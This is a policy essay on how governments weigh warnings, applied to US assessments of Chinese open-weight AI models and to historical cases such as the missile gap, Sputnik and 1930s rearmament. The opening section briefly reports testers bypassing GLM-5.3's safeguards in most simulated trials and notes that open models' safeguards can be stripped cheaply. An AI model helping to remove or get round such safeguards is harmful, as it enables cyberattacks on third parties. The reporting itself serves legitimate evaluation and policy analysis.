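Even an accurate estimate of how far a model lags can be a poor measure of its danger. CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards turned off to measure their full capabilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The House committees estimated that doing so for GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A criminal may therefore get more help from a Chinese model that is six months behind than from the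 latest American one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026).

GLM-5.3 shows why the two measures can lead to different conclusions. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that it was strong at building complete attacks by itself, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before and released only to selected defenders. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic sells competing models and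 has an interest in such findings, but CAISI, in its own assessment of 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The House committee chairs wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer held in cybersecurity. On these estimates the lead had hardly changed, but a model six months behind could now do serious damage.

The Commerce Department's own interests are also a problem. It promotes American industry and runs export controls, and its secretary can welcome or delay a finding about a foreign competitor. Lutnick responded to the September 2025 report by saying that "American AI dominates". The technical reports are more restrained and have included results favorable to foreign models. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks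 it tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. So there is little sign that politics has distorted the published numbers. Political control over what gets published, and when, is a more serious concern, especially after R1. A joint assessment with Britain should reduce this risk somewhat, because a second government would have the results.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Officials began threatening to respond to Kimi K3 before the testers had reported. In April 2026 the White House had already accused China of industrial-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reported that the House inquiry began the following week. On 20 July, four days after K3's release, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described renewed interest in restrictions.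 *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had attempted de facto bans before.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were stealing from American companies. The US and China were planning talks on AI for September, which may have been a reason for caution.

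On 23 July, the day the joint assessment appeared, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. According to Remler, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made such an accusation, alleging that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand and distilled Anthropic's Fable 5.

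The assessment could not resolve that dispute because it measured how well K3 could attack computers, while the case for sanctions depended on how Moonshot had built it. The results also did not clearly call for emergency measures, since K3 was well below the American frontier. To keep the weights out of circulation, a ban would have had to come before Moonshot published them, which it planned to do by 27 July, four days after the assessment.

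Most of what followed was further investigation and proposals. On 31 July the House chairs announced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that their inquiry would continue. In an article published after the assessment, Remler was still urging Bessent to carry out his threat, and he listed the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act among pending bills that would tighten chip export controls. In early September Congress advanced another bill, which would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A binding rule came in November, but it concerned Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, not the use of their models.

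The House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November, 120 days after the joint assessment. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the inquiry's subjects as including the origin and training of Chinese models, possible distillation, and the adequacy of American alternatives. American companies were still adopting the Chinese models then. The chairs recommended supporting American competitors, tracking where Chinese models are in use, sharing information on threats and penalizing illicit extraction. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that they also appealed to Trump to back low-cost American models. Congress was still considering tighter chip controls in early December.

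The chairs compared the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about their products in 2012, but small carriers kept buying them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove them. Remler's proposed budget for CAISI is a little over 1 per cent of that sum. "The response came far too late", the chairs wrote of Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI. The chairs, both critics of Chinese technology, chose these examples because the reply was slow and costly, so they aren't evidence of how often such warnings matter. The comparison is still apt in one respect, because a product gets harder to remove as more people depend on it.

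### No duty to act

CAISI's mandate requires it to evaluate Chinese models and publish what it finds. The mandate does not require anyone else to respond, and it sets no score or lag that would trigger a response. NIST can issue guidelines on its own authority but cannot make them binding. Other bodies sometimes make them binding by adopting them. Defence contracts, for instance, now require compliance with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information.

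Remler points to a Commerce Department programme on information and communications technology, under which the government could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese AI services. The department used it in June 2024 to prohibit the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict a whole category of connected-vehicle technology from China and Russia. A CAISI report could supply evidence for a similar rule on AI models and help it survive a legal challenge, but officials would still have to choose to start the process, as they did in those two cases.

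An existing measure may also fail to address the problem that a test identifies. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but it does not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

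## Why leaders doubt or postpone acting on a warning

No test result obliges a government to respond, so whoever gives a warning has to persuade the people who can act on it. In a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl drew on experimental psychology to argue that people's ability to detect a signal depends on how clearly it stands out from the noise, what they expect to find, and what they stand to gain or lose by recognizing it. Leaders can therefore dismiss strong evidence because they stand to lose by accepting it.

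*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. A warning can combine claims about what is happening, why it matters and what to do. A prime minister might accept that a rival's new model writes better attack code but doubt that it threatens the country, or accept the threat but reject a proposed ban.

In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), the same three scholars conclude that earlier research on conflict prevention counted too many reports as warnings. Analysts and diplomats often hedged their message heavily or buried it in routine reporting, so a leader who did not react may never have noticed a warning. This challenges Betts's emphasis on disbelief, though their evidence concerns conflicts in foreign countries rather than attacks on the leader's own.

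### Reasons for doubt

Leaders need more evidence to accept a warning that contradicts their expectations. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) suggests that European officials may have underestimated COVID-19 partly because they had planned for influenza, whereas many Asian leaders had more dangerous viruses in mind. Asking for better evidence of an unlikely event than of a likely one is reasonable, but this becomes a problem when people reinterpret each new fact to fit what they already believe, as Israeli analysts did with Egyptian troop movements in 1973.

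Ambiguous evidence makes it easier for leaders to doubt a warning or postpone acting on it. Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, observed in *Warning Intelligence* that people can distrust even plentiful evidence, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise attack to hide it better. New signs can also become scarce shortly before an attack, so a sceptic can find reassurance in either many reports or few.

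Leaders may also doubt a warning because they suspect the messenger's motives. Meyer notes that they hear many warnings, typically tied to requests for more spending, and learn to look for the interest behind each one. This precaution is sensible because some informants do profit from alarm, as in the British naval scare of 1909, but it can also lead leaders to dismiss true warnings. Meyer cites a New York Times investigation suggesting that American officials discounted some early COVID-19 warnings because they suspected political bias about China.

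Meyer found that the most effective warners tend to have the leader's personal trust, a record of accurate warnings and a political outlook similar to the leader's. They also understand the leader's priorities and take professional risks to get their message across. Of these traits, only the record has much to do with accuracy, so a persuasive warning may still be wrong.

False alarms can damage trust in later warnings, even warnings from people who had nothing to do with the false alarms. Critics accused the British government of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, and many officials still remembered this when COVID-19 arrived. KCSI points out that a successful warning can also damage trust, because a threat that leaders prevent may look like one that never existed. Intelligence services may then become more reluctant to warn.

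### Reasons for delay

Leaders who believe a warning may still put off replying. George and Holl noted that taking a warning seriously can force leaders to make difficult or unpalatable decisions, which gives them a motive to keep doubting it. The motive is stronger if the warning implies that an existing policy has failed. For instance, a president who has spent a year negotiating with a rival might have to admit that the rival used the time to arm.

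Officials may not consider some replies at all. Meyer cites a Reuters account that British officials did not examine the Chinese and Italian Covid-19 lockdowns in depth because they at first found such measures inconceivable for Britain. He advises warners to offer leaders options they could act on at once, but a warner who proposes something politically impossible loses credibility. Modelling by Imperial College London was persuasive partly because it showed how death rates might develop under each policy the government was discussing.

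Leaders are also tempted to postpone a reply because its drawbacks are immediate and visible, while its benefits are uncertain and may never be obvious. Waiting is sometimes the right choice, since better evidence may arrive, but that depends on how much harm the delay would do.

### When a warning justifies a reply

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has made a dangerous breakthrough. A report then arrives that is four times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not. To update the probability, the leader multiplies the odds by four:

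Odds before the report = 5/95 = 1/19

Odds after the report = 4 × 1/19 = 4/19

Probability after the report = 4/(4 + 19), or about 17 per cent

A full reply costs 10 units. It saves 50 if the threat is real and nothing if it is not, so it is worth making only if the probability of a real threat exceeds

cost/saving = 10/50 = 20 per cent.

At 17 per cent, the leader waits. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 16/19, or a probability of about 46 per cent. That would have been more than enough to justify the original reply, but the delay has cut the saving to 20. The threshold is now 10/20, or 50 per cent, so the leader waits again.

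On these numbers the full reply was never worth making, and the leader's mistake was to consider no other. A partial reply that cost 2 units and saved 15 would have had a threshold of 2/15, about 13 per cent. It would have been worth making at the first report, when its expected saving of about 2.6 units exceeded its cost.

George and Holl also argued that leaders can use an uncertain warning well, for example by gathering more information, reducing their vulnerability or rehearsing the decision. If such preparation had kept the saving from a later full reply at 30 instead of 20, the threshold would have been 33 per cent, and the second report would have justified the full reply.

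The causes of doubt and delay affect different parts of this calculation. A leader who initially put the probability of a real threat at 1 per cent would need three reports, not two, to pass the original 20 per cent threshold. If past false alarms led the leader to judge the first report only twice as likely to appear if the threat were real as if it were not, the probability would rise to just under 10 per cent, too low even for the partial reply. A leader committed to good relations with the rival might put the cost of a full reply at 20, which would double the threshold.

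Real leaders rarely have figures like these, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. With a starting probability of 6 per cent instead of 5, the first report would have justified the full reply. The calculation is better for comparing replies than for settling a close decision. It also includes false alarms. After the first report, there is still an 83 per cent chance that the threat does not exist, in which case the partial reply wastes 2 units and the full reply wastes 10.

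### The American missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik less than six weeks later. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the American estimates in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

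| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Date the force would exist |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, as a possibility | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers, as the probable number | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

The Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The first American ICBM entered service in September 1959, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

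American intelligence knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but very little about production and deployment. In a draft briefing of February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out. They also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not prove there were none.

With so little evidence, the estimates depended heavily on assumptions. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate. An earlier American alarm about Soviet bombers had proved false, but American analysts presumed from the small bomber force that Moscow had shifted its effort to missiles, rather than becoming more sceptical.

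Some people also had reasons to exaggerate Soviet missile strength. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. The American air force's budget stood to gain from a larger threat. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the air force in 1960 expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the army and navy expected about 50. Public debate made the problem worse by comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build.

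After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for a further $1.34 billion for Polaris missile submarines and $96 million for the land-based Minuteman missile (Kennedy, 1961, *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*). The Minuteman plan included factory capacity to double production if necessary.

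The false alarm does not explain all of this spending. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. Kennedy argued that the country needed weapons that could survive a surprise attack, however many missiles each side had, and described the cost as insurance. McNamara warned in his budget review, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that about two-thirds of American bombers normally had no protection against such an attack. Still, this insurance was worth less against four Soviet launchers than against 200. McNamara later called the gap a myth that did great harm, in a taped conversation with Kennedy played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

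Officials also doubted accurate intelligence. According to a Department of Defense history, an intelligence working group reported in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site. This contradicted the official estimate, which changed little until after the presidential election that November. The group's finding was hard to confirm because proving that missiles did not exist required photographs of all the likely sites. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights.

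Analysts made the correction in September 1961, 17 months after the working group's report. Their new estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), relied on good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Air force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50 launchers. But the new evidence supported earlier estimates of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

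### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The agencies had some reason for these judgments, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and inspectors found after the Gulf War of 1991 that its nuclear programme was more advanced than Western intelligence had realized. Having missed that programme, analysts were anxious not to miss another, and took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of concealment.

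Some of the evidence was also less independent than it looked. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, known as Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. American officials repeated his account in several documents, which made the case seem stronger without adding any evidence. In the worked example, a second report that only repeats the first leaves the probability at 17 per cent.

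United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no militarily significant stockpiles before the war and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people, according to KCSI, and the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2014 that Congress had provided about $815 billion for it.

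In this case leaders believed the warning and acted on it without delay. President George W. Bush's administration already favoured removing Saddam Hussein, and the warning supported that policy. Commitment to a policy can therefore make leaders too quick to believe a warning, as well as too slow. The administration's commitment also makes the effect of the intelligence hard to measure, because it might have gone to war on weaker evidence or for other reasons.

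War is so destructive that a threat must be far more likely to be real to justify one than to justify a milder response. Further inspections in Iraq were one such response, and the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was still asking for more months shortly before the invasion. The administration argued that waiting was dangerous, but the inspectors' failure to find stockpiles should have lowered its estimate of the danger. The invasion could not be undone, whereas the United States could have cancelled some of the missiles it ordered during the missile gap. Being wrong about the stockpiles also made later American warnings less credible, including those before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

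### Evidence of an AI breakthrough

Testers can measure a released AI model much more directly than the CIA could count Soviet missiles, but the results may still be ambiguous. A high benchmark score is weak evidence of a breakthrough if an ordinary model could get it by training on the questions. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough. If a strong score on a public test is 80 per cent likely with a breakthrough and 40 per cent likely without one, seeing that score should raise the leader's estimate to just under 10 per cent. If the figures for a private test such as PortBench were 60 and 5 per cent, a strong score should raise the estimate from 5 to about 39 per cent.

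Even when a score is accurate, leaders may be unsure what it means for security. When estimates of a lag differ as widely as they did for DeepSeek V4, leaders can choose the one that supports what they already prefer, whether that is not acting or tightening controls.

Company claims need the same scrutiny as Khrushchev's boasts and the air force's estimates. A Chinese developer has commercial reasons to advertise its model's strength, and an American competitor may benefit if the government restricts that model. Their claims can still be true, as with Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3, which CAISI's assessment broadly supported. Independent testing is more useful than more coverage of the original claim, because news stories that repeat a company's announcement add no new evidence.

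When a rival keeps its unreleased systems secret, officials face the same problem the missile analysts did. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the models inside it can do. If officials hear nothing, they may conclude that a rival has no stronger model or that it is hiding one, but silence alone supports neither conclusion. They can look for other traces, such as unusual chip purchases, but a company may buy chips to serve customers rather than train a better model. Officials may also overlook public evidence. Meyer found that foreign policy leaders often trust secret human sources more than expert judgement based on open sources, but much of the useful evidence of China's progress before DeepSeek-R1 was public.

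When the evidence is this uncertain, the best early replies would be useful even if the breakthrough proved false. Governments could pay for more testing or fix vulnerable software, and could agree on such measures before a warning arrives. A broad ban or sanctions would need stronger evidence because a mistake would do more harm. Officials should also avoid describing every inexpensive precaution as a response to a proven breakthrough, because leaders might take a real one less seriously after several proved false.

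## How domestic politics blocks or speeds a reply

Leaders who believe a warning still need other politicians, officials and voters to accept the burdens of a reply. Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, bases his theory of underbalancing on this dependence. In his 2004 article *Unanswered Threats*, he argued that the states most likely to underbalance are fragmented ones, whose leaders have to worry about politics at home. He later expanded the article into a book. According to E-International Relations' review of the book, also titled *Unanswered Threats*, he holds that a state underbalances only if the aggressor is dangerous and cannot be appeased, and the state's own efforts are essential to deter or defeat it.

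### Schweller's four factors

Elite consensus is agreement among leaders about the threat and the remedy. Leaders who agree that a rival is dangerous can still deadlock over the remedy. If a cabinet is split evenly between those who want a bigger air force, a bigger army and an alliance, no plan has a majority.

Elite cohesion is the absence of lasting splits among a country's leaders, whether by party, ideology, religion or government department. Where the splits are deep, each group judges a reply partly by whether it would strengthen its opponents at home.

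Social cohesion affects how the public responds to a threat. People who feel they belong to one community, and that all of it is in danger, are more willing to pay taxes and serve in the army. Schweller thinks a badly fragmented society may surrender or even fall into civil war.

A government is vulnerable if it is unstable or if many citizens doubt its right to rule. If it fears revolution, it will struggle to compete in an arms race or to rouse public concern about a foreign threat.

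Consensus and cohesion among leaders mostly affect the decision step, while social cohesion and vulnerability mostly affect the money and execution steps.

### Britain and France in the 1930s

From 1919 until March 1932, British governments planned as if no major war would come within ten years. Hitler took power in January 1933 and withdrew Germany from the League of Nations that October. A month later, a British committee began to list the worst gaps in the armed forces. The army figures below come from Hansard (1938), Parliament's record of debates and written answers.

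| Financial year beginning | Army spending | Change on previous year | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | £37.5m | +4% | Germany leaves the League of Nations |
| 1934 | £39.6m | +6% | The Treasury gets the committee's five-year programme cut from £71m to £50m |
| 1935 | £44.5m | +12% | Rearmament begins after a white paper in March |
| 1936 | £54.2m | +22% | A new minister coordinates defence |
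| 1937 | £82.2m (estimate) | +52% | Parliament allows borrowing for defence |
| 1938 | £106.5m (estimate) | +30% | Britain and France sign the Munich agreement |

Two years after Hitler took power, British army spending was only 19 per cent higher. The Treasury had halved the army's share of the new money and given more to the air force. Spending on all three services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, or from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent of national income, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. It was the largest peacetime increase in British history, but much of it came late.

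Schweller argues that ministers put stability at home ahead of security abroad. After the Depression, voters wanted social spending and would not accept much more for defence. Leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat but disagreed about how to respond. Some favoured more active appeasement, while others supported Winston Churchill's call for an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

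The Treasury's caution may also have been strategic. From 1935 it limited the pace of rearmament for fear of financial instability, a policy known as "rationing", according to the Council on Geostrategy. Britain expected to win a long war if it avoided losing a short one, and it needed a sound economy to do so. If ministers believed this, some of the delay came from a judgement about how to win, not from giving in to voters. The two motives are hard to separate because both would have led to the same budget. The Treasury may also have overestimated the danger, since the economic historian Mark Thomas later calculated that rearmament had created more than a million jobs by 1938. Though late, the reply gave the air force enough modern fighters to defend Britain in 1940.

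France fits the theory better. Schweller divides its leaders into optimists who thought Hitler was bluffing, realists who thought only the threat of war would stop him, and pessimists who would have given him eastern Europe to keep peace in the west. By his count, the prime minister changed 35 times between the wars. When Léon Blum became the country's first socialist and first Jewish prime minister in 1936, some nationalist deputies declared that "only Hitler can save France from the Left", according to The New York Review of Books. Politicians who thought this way would not unite behind a plan to resist Germany, however good the intelligence was.

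Schweller also compares two periods in France. Between 1877 and 1898, republicans and opponents of the Church resisted military spending because they feared it would help the Church and the royalists regain power. Those groups then lost influence, and France balanced more firmly against the same rival. But the economy was also growing faster by then, which made weapons easier to afford. France had also completed its alliance with Russia in 1894, when it was supposedly too divided to balance.

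Hindsight is a problem here, as it is with surprise attacks. Almost every democracy has quarrelling leaders and a government that fears the next election, so a historian who knows a reply came late can usually find a division to blame. A fair test of whether division delays replies would include divided states that replied quickly, such as the United States after Sputnik.

### What Washington knew before Sputnik

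The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), showed from declassified records that President Eisenhower had long expected it. In September 1954 a CIA official, Richard Bissell, advised that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and urged that the United States launch first, for the prestige. US intelligence estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so that year.

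These estimates gave strategic warning. According to the CIA's introduction to the records, its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. But on 5 July the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that his analysts lacked the evidence to say when a launch was probable. A report of 30 September, four days before Sputnik's launch, left the impression that it was still some way off. Ryan and Keeley wrote in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had an interest in correcting its reputation for missing Sputnik. Still, the dated estimates support their account, and they also quote an internal review that found the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

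Eisenhower was warned that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first, but he chose not to race. In 1955 his administration picked the navy's Vanguard rocket over an army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard was expected to produce better science, and it kept the satellite separate from military missiles, which had priority. Eisenhower also wanted to establish that satellites could lawfully pass over other countries, since he hoped to use them for reconnaissance. Sputnik set that precedent when it crossed many borders and no government protested.

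The public and most of Congress knew much less. The CIA had told a few senior members about the satellite programme. It briefed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy five times on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but its records of those sessions contain no mention of a satellite.

So the public learned far more from the launch than the president did. The government did learn something, because the CIA had been unable to confirm or deny the ICBM test that Moscow announced in August, and a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit made the claim more credible. But Eisenhower had received the main warning 22 months earlier, and most of the new activity began only after the public became alarmed.

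### The reply to Sputnik

| Date | Event | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 1957 | Eisenhower asks for an army rocket as a backup | 4 |
| 8 November | The order reaches the army's rocket team | 35 |
| 25 November | Senate hearings begin | 52 |
| 31 January 1958 | The army launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite | 119 |
| 7 February | ARPA comes into being | 126 |
| 29 July | Eisenhower signs the act creating NASA | 298 |
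| 2 September | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act | 333 |
| 1 October | NASA opens | 362 |

Eisenhower tried to calm people. At a press conference on 9 October he said that Sputnik did not worry him "one iota", and many Americans concluded that he was out of touch. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. According to NASA's history of the period, he saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his career and his party. He called 73 witnesses to his hearings, which kept the subject in the news for weeks.

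The president's own order needed no vote, but it took a month to reach the people who had to carry it out. Congress passed the NASA bill less than four months after Eisenhower proposed the agency on 2 April. The House and Senate disagreed about a policy board, which Eisenhower thought would usurp his authority. He and Johnson settled the dispute in one meeting on 7 July by agreeing that the president would chair the board.

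NASA could open quickly because most of it already existed. According to NASA, it took about 8,000 of its first 8,240 staff, along with five research sites, from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research body. A member of the panel that considered the options had warned that creating a wholly new agency would take too long.

The education act also followed decades of Senate resistance to federal aid for schools. After Sputnik's launch, a committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits the bill's two sponsors with renaming it accordingly. Public alarm therefore helped people who had a proposal ready, whether or not Sputnik was their reason for wanting it.

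### How democratic politics delays and speeds a reply

A new American law usually has to pass a committee in each chamber, both full chambers and the president. Any of these five can stop it. If each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the bill has a 33 per cent chance of passing. If a shock modestly raises each chance, to 95 per cent, the bill's chance more than doubles, to 77 per cent.

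Elections can delay a reply before anyone proposes a law. In November 1936 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the Commons that campaigning for rearmament a few years earlier would have made his defeat certain. Organized interests also cause delay. Until March 1938 the British cabinet required that rearmament not interfere with normal trade, which suited manufacturers with civilian orders.

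Political opposition can speed up a government's reply or slow it down. After Sputnik, Johnson attacked Eisenhower for doing too little, so every delay gave the Democrats another argument. In Britain, the Labour Party voted against the yearly military budgets until 1937, and Baldwin could expect opposition if he did too much. Churchill and other critics pressed him to do more, and he created the post of defence coordination minister in March 1936 partly in answer to them. Disagreement among leaders sped up the reply to Sputnik because the opposition wanted more action and controlled the Senate, although Schweller treats such disagreement as an obstacle.

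Public debate can also expose mistakes that a government would rather not discuss. At Johnson's hearings, the head of Vanguard said his rocket could have beaten Sputnik if the government had given it higher priority, and a senior Pentagon official conceded that the army should have been given the job.

Parliamentary consent also makes it easier to raise money once people accept the need. According to Hansard (1948), British defence spending averaged £112 million a year from 1922 to 1934 and £242 million a year over the next four years. Only about a fifth of the four-year total of £968 million came from the special defence loan.

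### Whether democracies are slower

Baldwin also said in that 1936 speech that a democracy was always two years behind a dictator. Comparative research gives his claim only partial support, and much of it measures something other than speed. The most direct evidence comes from the pandemic. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Homogeneous Diffusion of COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Across Heterogeneous Countries*, examined when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as school closures. Stronger democracies were slower to act but more responsive to what other countries did. The study offers little evidence about dictatorships, though, and lockdowns restrict freedoms that democracies have particular reason to protect, so a government that hesitates over a curfew might not hesitate over a research budget.

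In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies win more often than other states, mainly because they choose wars they can win and their soldiers fight better. They did not find that democracies put more of their resources into war. Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argued in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) that representative governments can borrow more over a long rivalry because lenders trust them to repay. A democracy might therefore start late but keep up its effort for longer, which would matter much more in a contest lasting decades than in one lasting months.

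This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of regime type on how quickly governments respond. Democracies also tend to be richer, which could itself affect their speed. Dictatorships' archives are often closed, so researchers may not know when a dictator first heard a warning. Stalin had few people to persuade in 1941, but he didn't believe the warnings of a German invasion and lost the time that a democracy might have lost to deliberation.

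### American politics and AI in 2026

Nobody can yet say whether the United States is underbalancing in Schweller's strict sense, because that depends on how dangerous China's AI proves to be. But the factors he identifies can help explain why American legislation has moved slowly.

Congress is close to a consensus on the threat, but leaders disagree about the remedy. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. A month earlier, President Trump had said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. The bill was still pending when Kimi K3 came out in July. British leaders in the later 1930s similarly agreed about the danger but not about what to do.

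Splits over AI policy run within the Republican Party and between companies more than between the two parties. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. This spending is aimed at domestic rules more than at China policy, but it gives members of Congress a reason to be careful with any AI bill in an election year.

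Public opinion does not clearly favour a faster race. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. People who worry about AI itself may want their government to slow down, whatever China does. In 1957, by contrast, Americans feared the Soviet Union, and a bigger American programme was the obvious response.

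DeepSeek-R1 came closest to causing a public shock. On 27 January 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The NASA act came 298 days after Sputnik, but Congress had passed no comparable law 298 days after R1's release. One reason may be that R1 narrowed an American lead, whereas Sputnik put the Soviet Union visibly ahead. Another is that Johnson's party controlled Congress and could call hearings against a president of the other party. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers, so Democrats could criticize the administration but not set the agenda. Much of the pressure in the House came from Republican committee chairs, who had less to gain from embarrassing their own president.

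## The 1909 naval scare and Britain's rapid rearmament

In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed that Germany had promised contracts for two large warships months ahead of its published schedule. About nine months later the British government committed to eight new ships of the latest type, up from two in the previous year's programme. This was quick for a divided cabinet that had promised to save money. But the warning was only half right, because Germany ordered the ships early but did not finish them early.

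### A standard that anyone could count

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, was faster and carried more heavy guns than any earlier battleship. It made older battleships less valuable, and Britain had far more of those than anyone else, so a rival could now hope to catch up by building enough of the new ships, known as dreadnoughts. People at the time counted dreadnoughts together with battle cruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

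The British public judged the navy by the two-power standard, under which its modern battleships and battle cruisers should outnumber those of the next two naval powers combined. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, preferred to compare the total strength of the fleets, including older ships. But when the Commons debated the navy on 16 March 1909, both sides argued about Germany alone (Hansard, 1909). Arthur Balfour, the Conservative opposition leader, said that Britain was losing even a "one-Power standard". The Spectator (1909) called for two British capital ships for every German one.

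These rules set very different targets. If Germany had 13 dreadnoughts, Britain needed 14 to stay ahead and 26 to meet The Spectator's standard. If Germany had 17, Britain needed 18 or 34. But with any of the rules, Britain could use a report about German shipyards to calculate how many ships to order.

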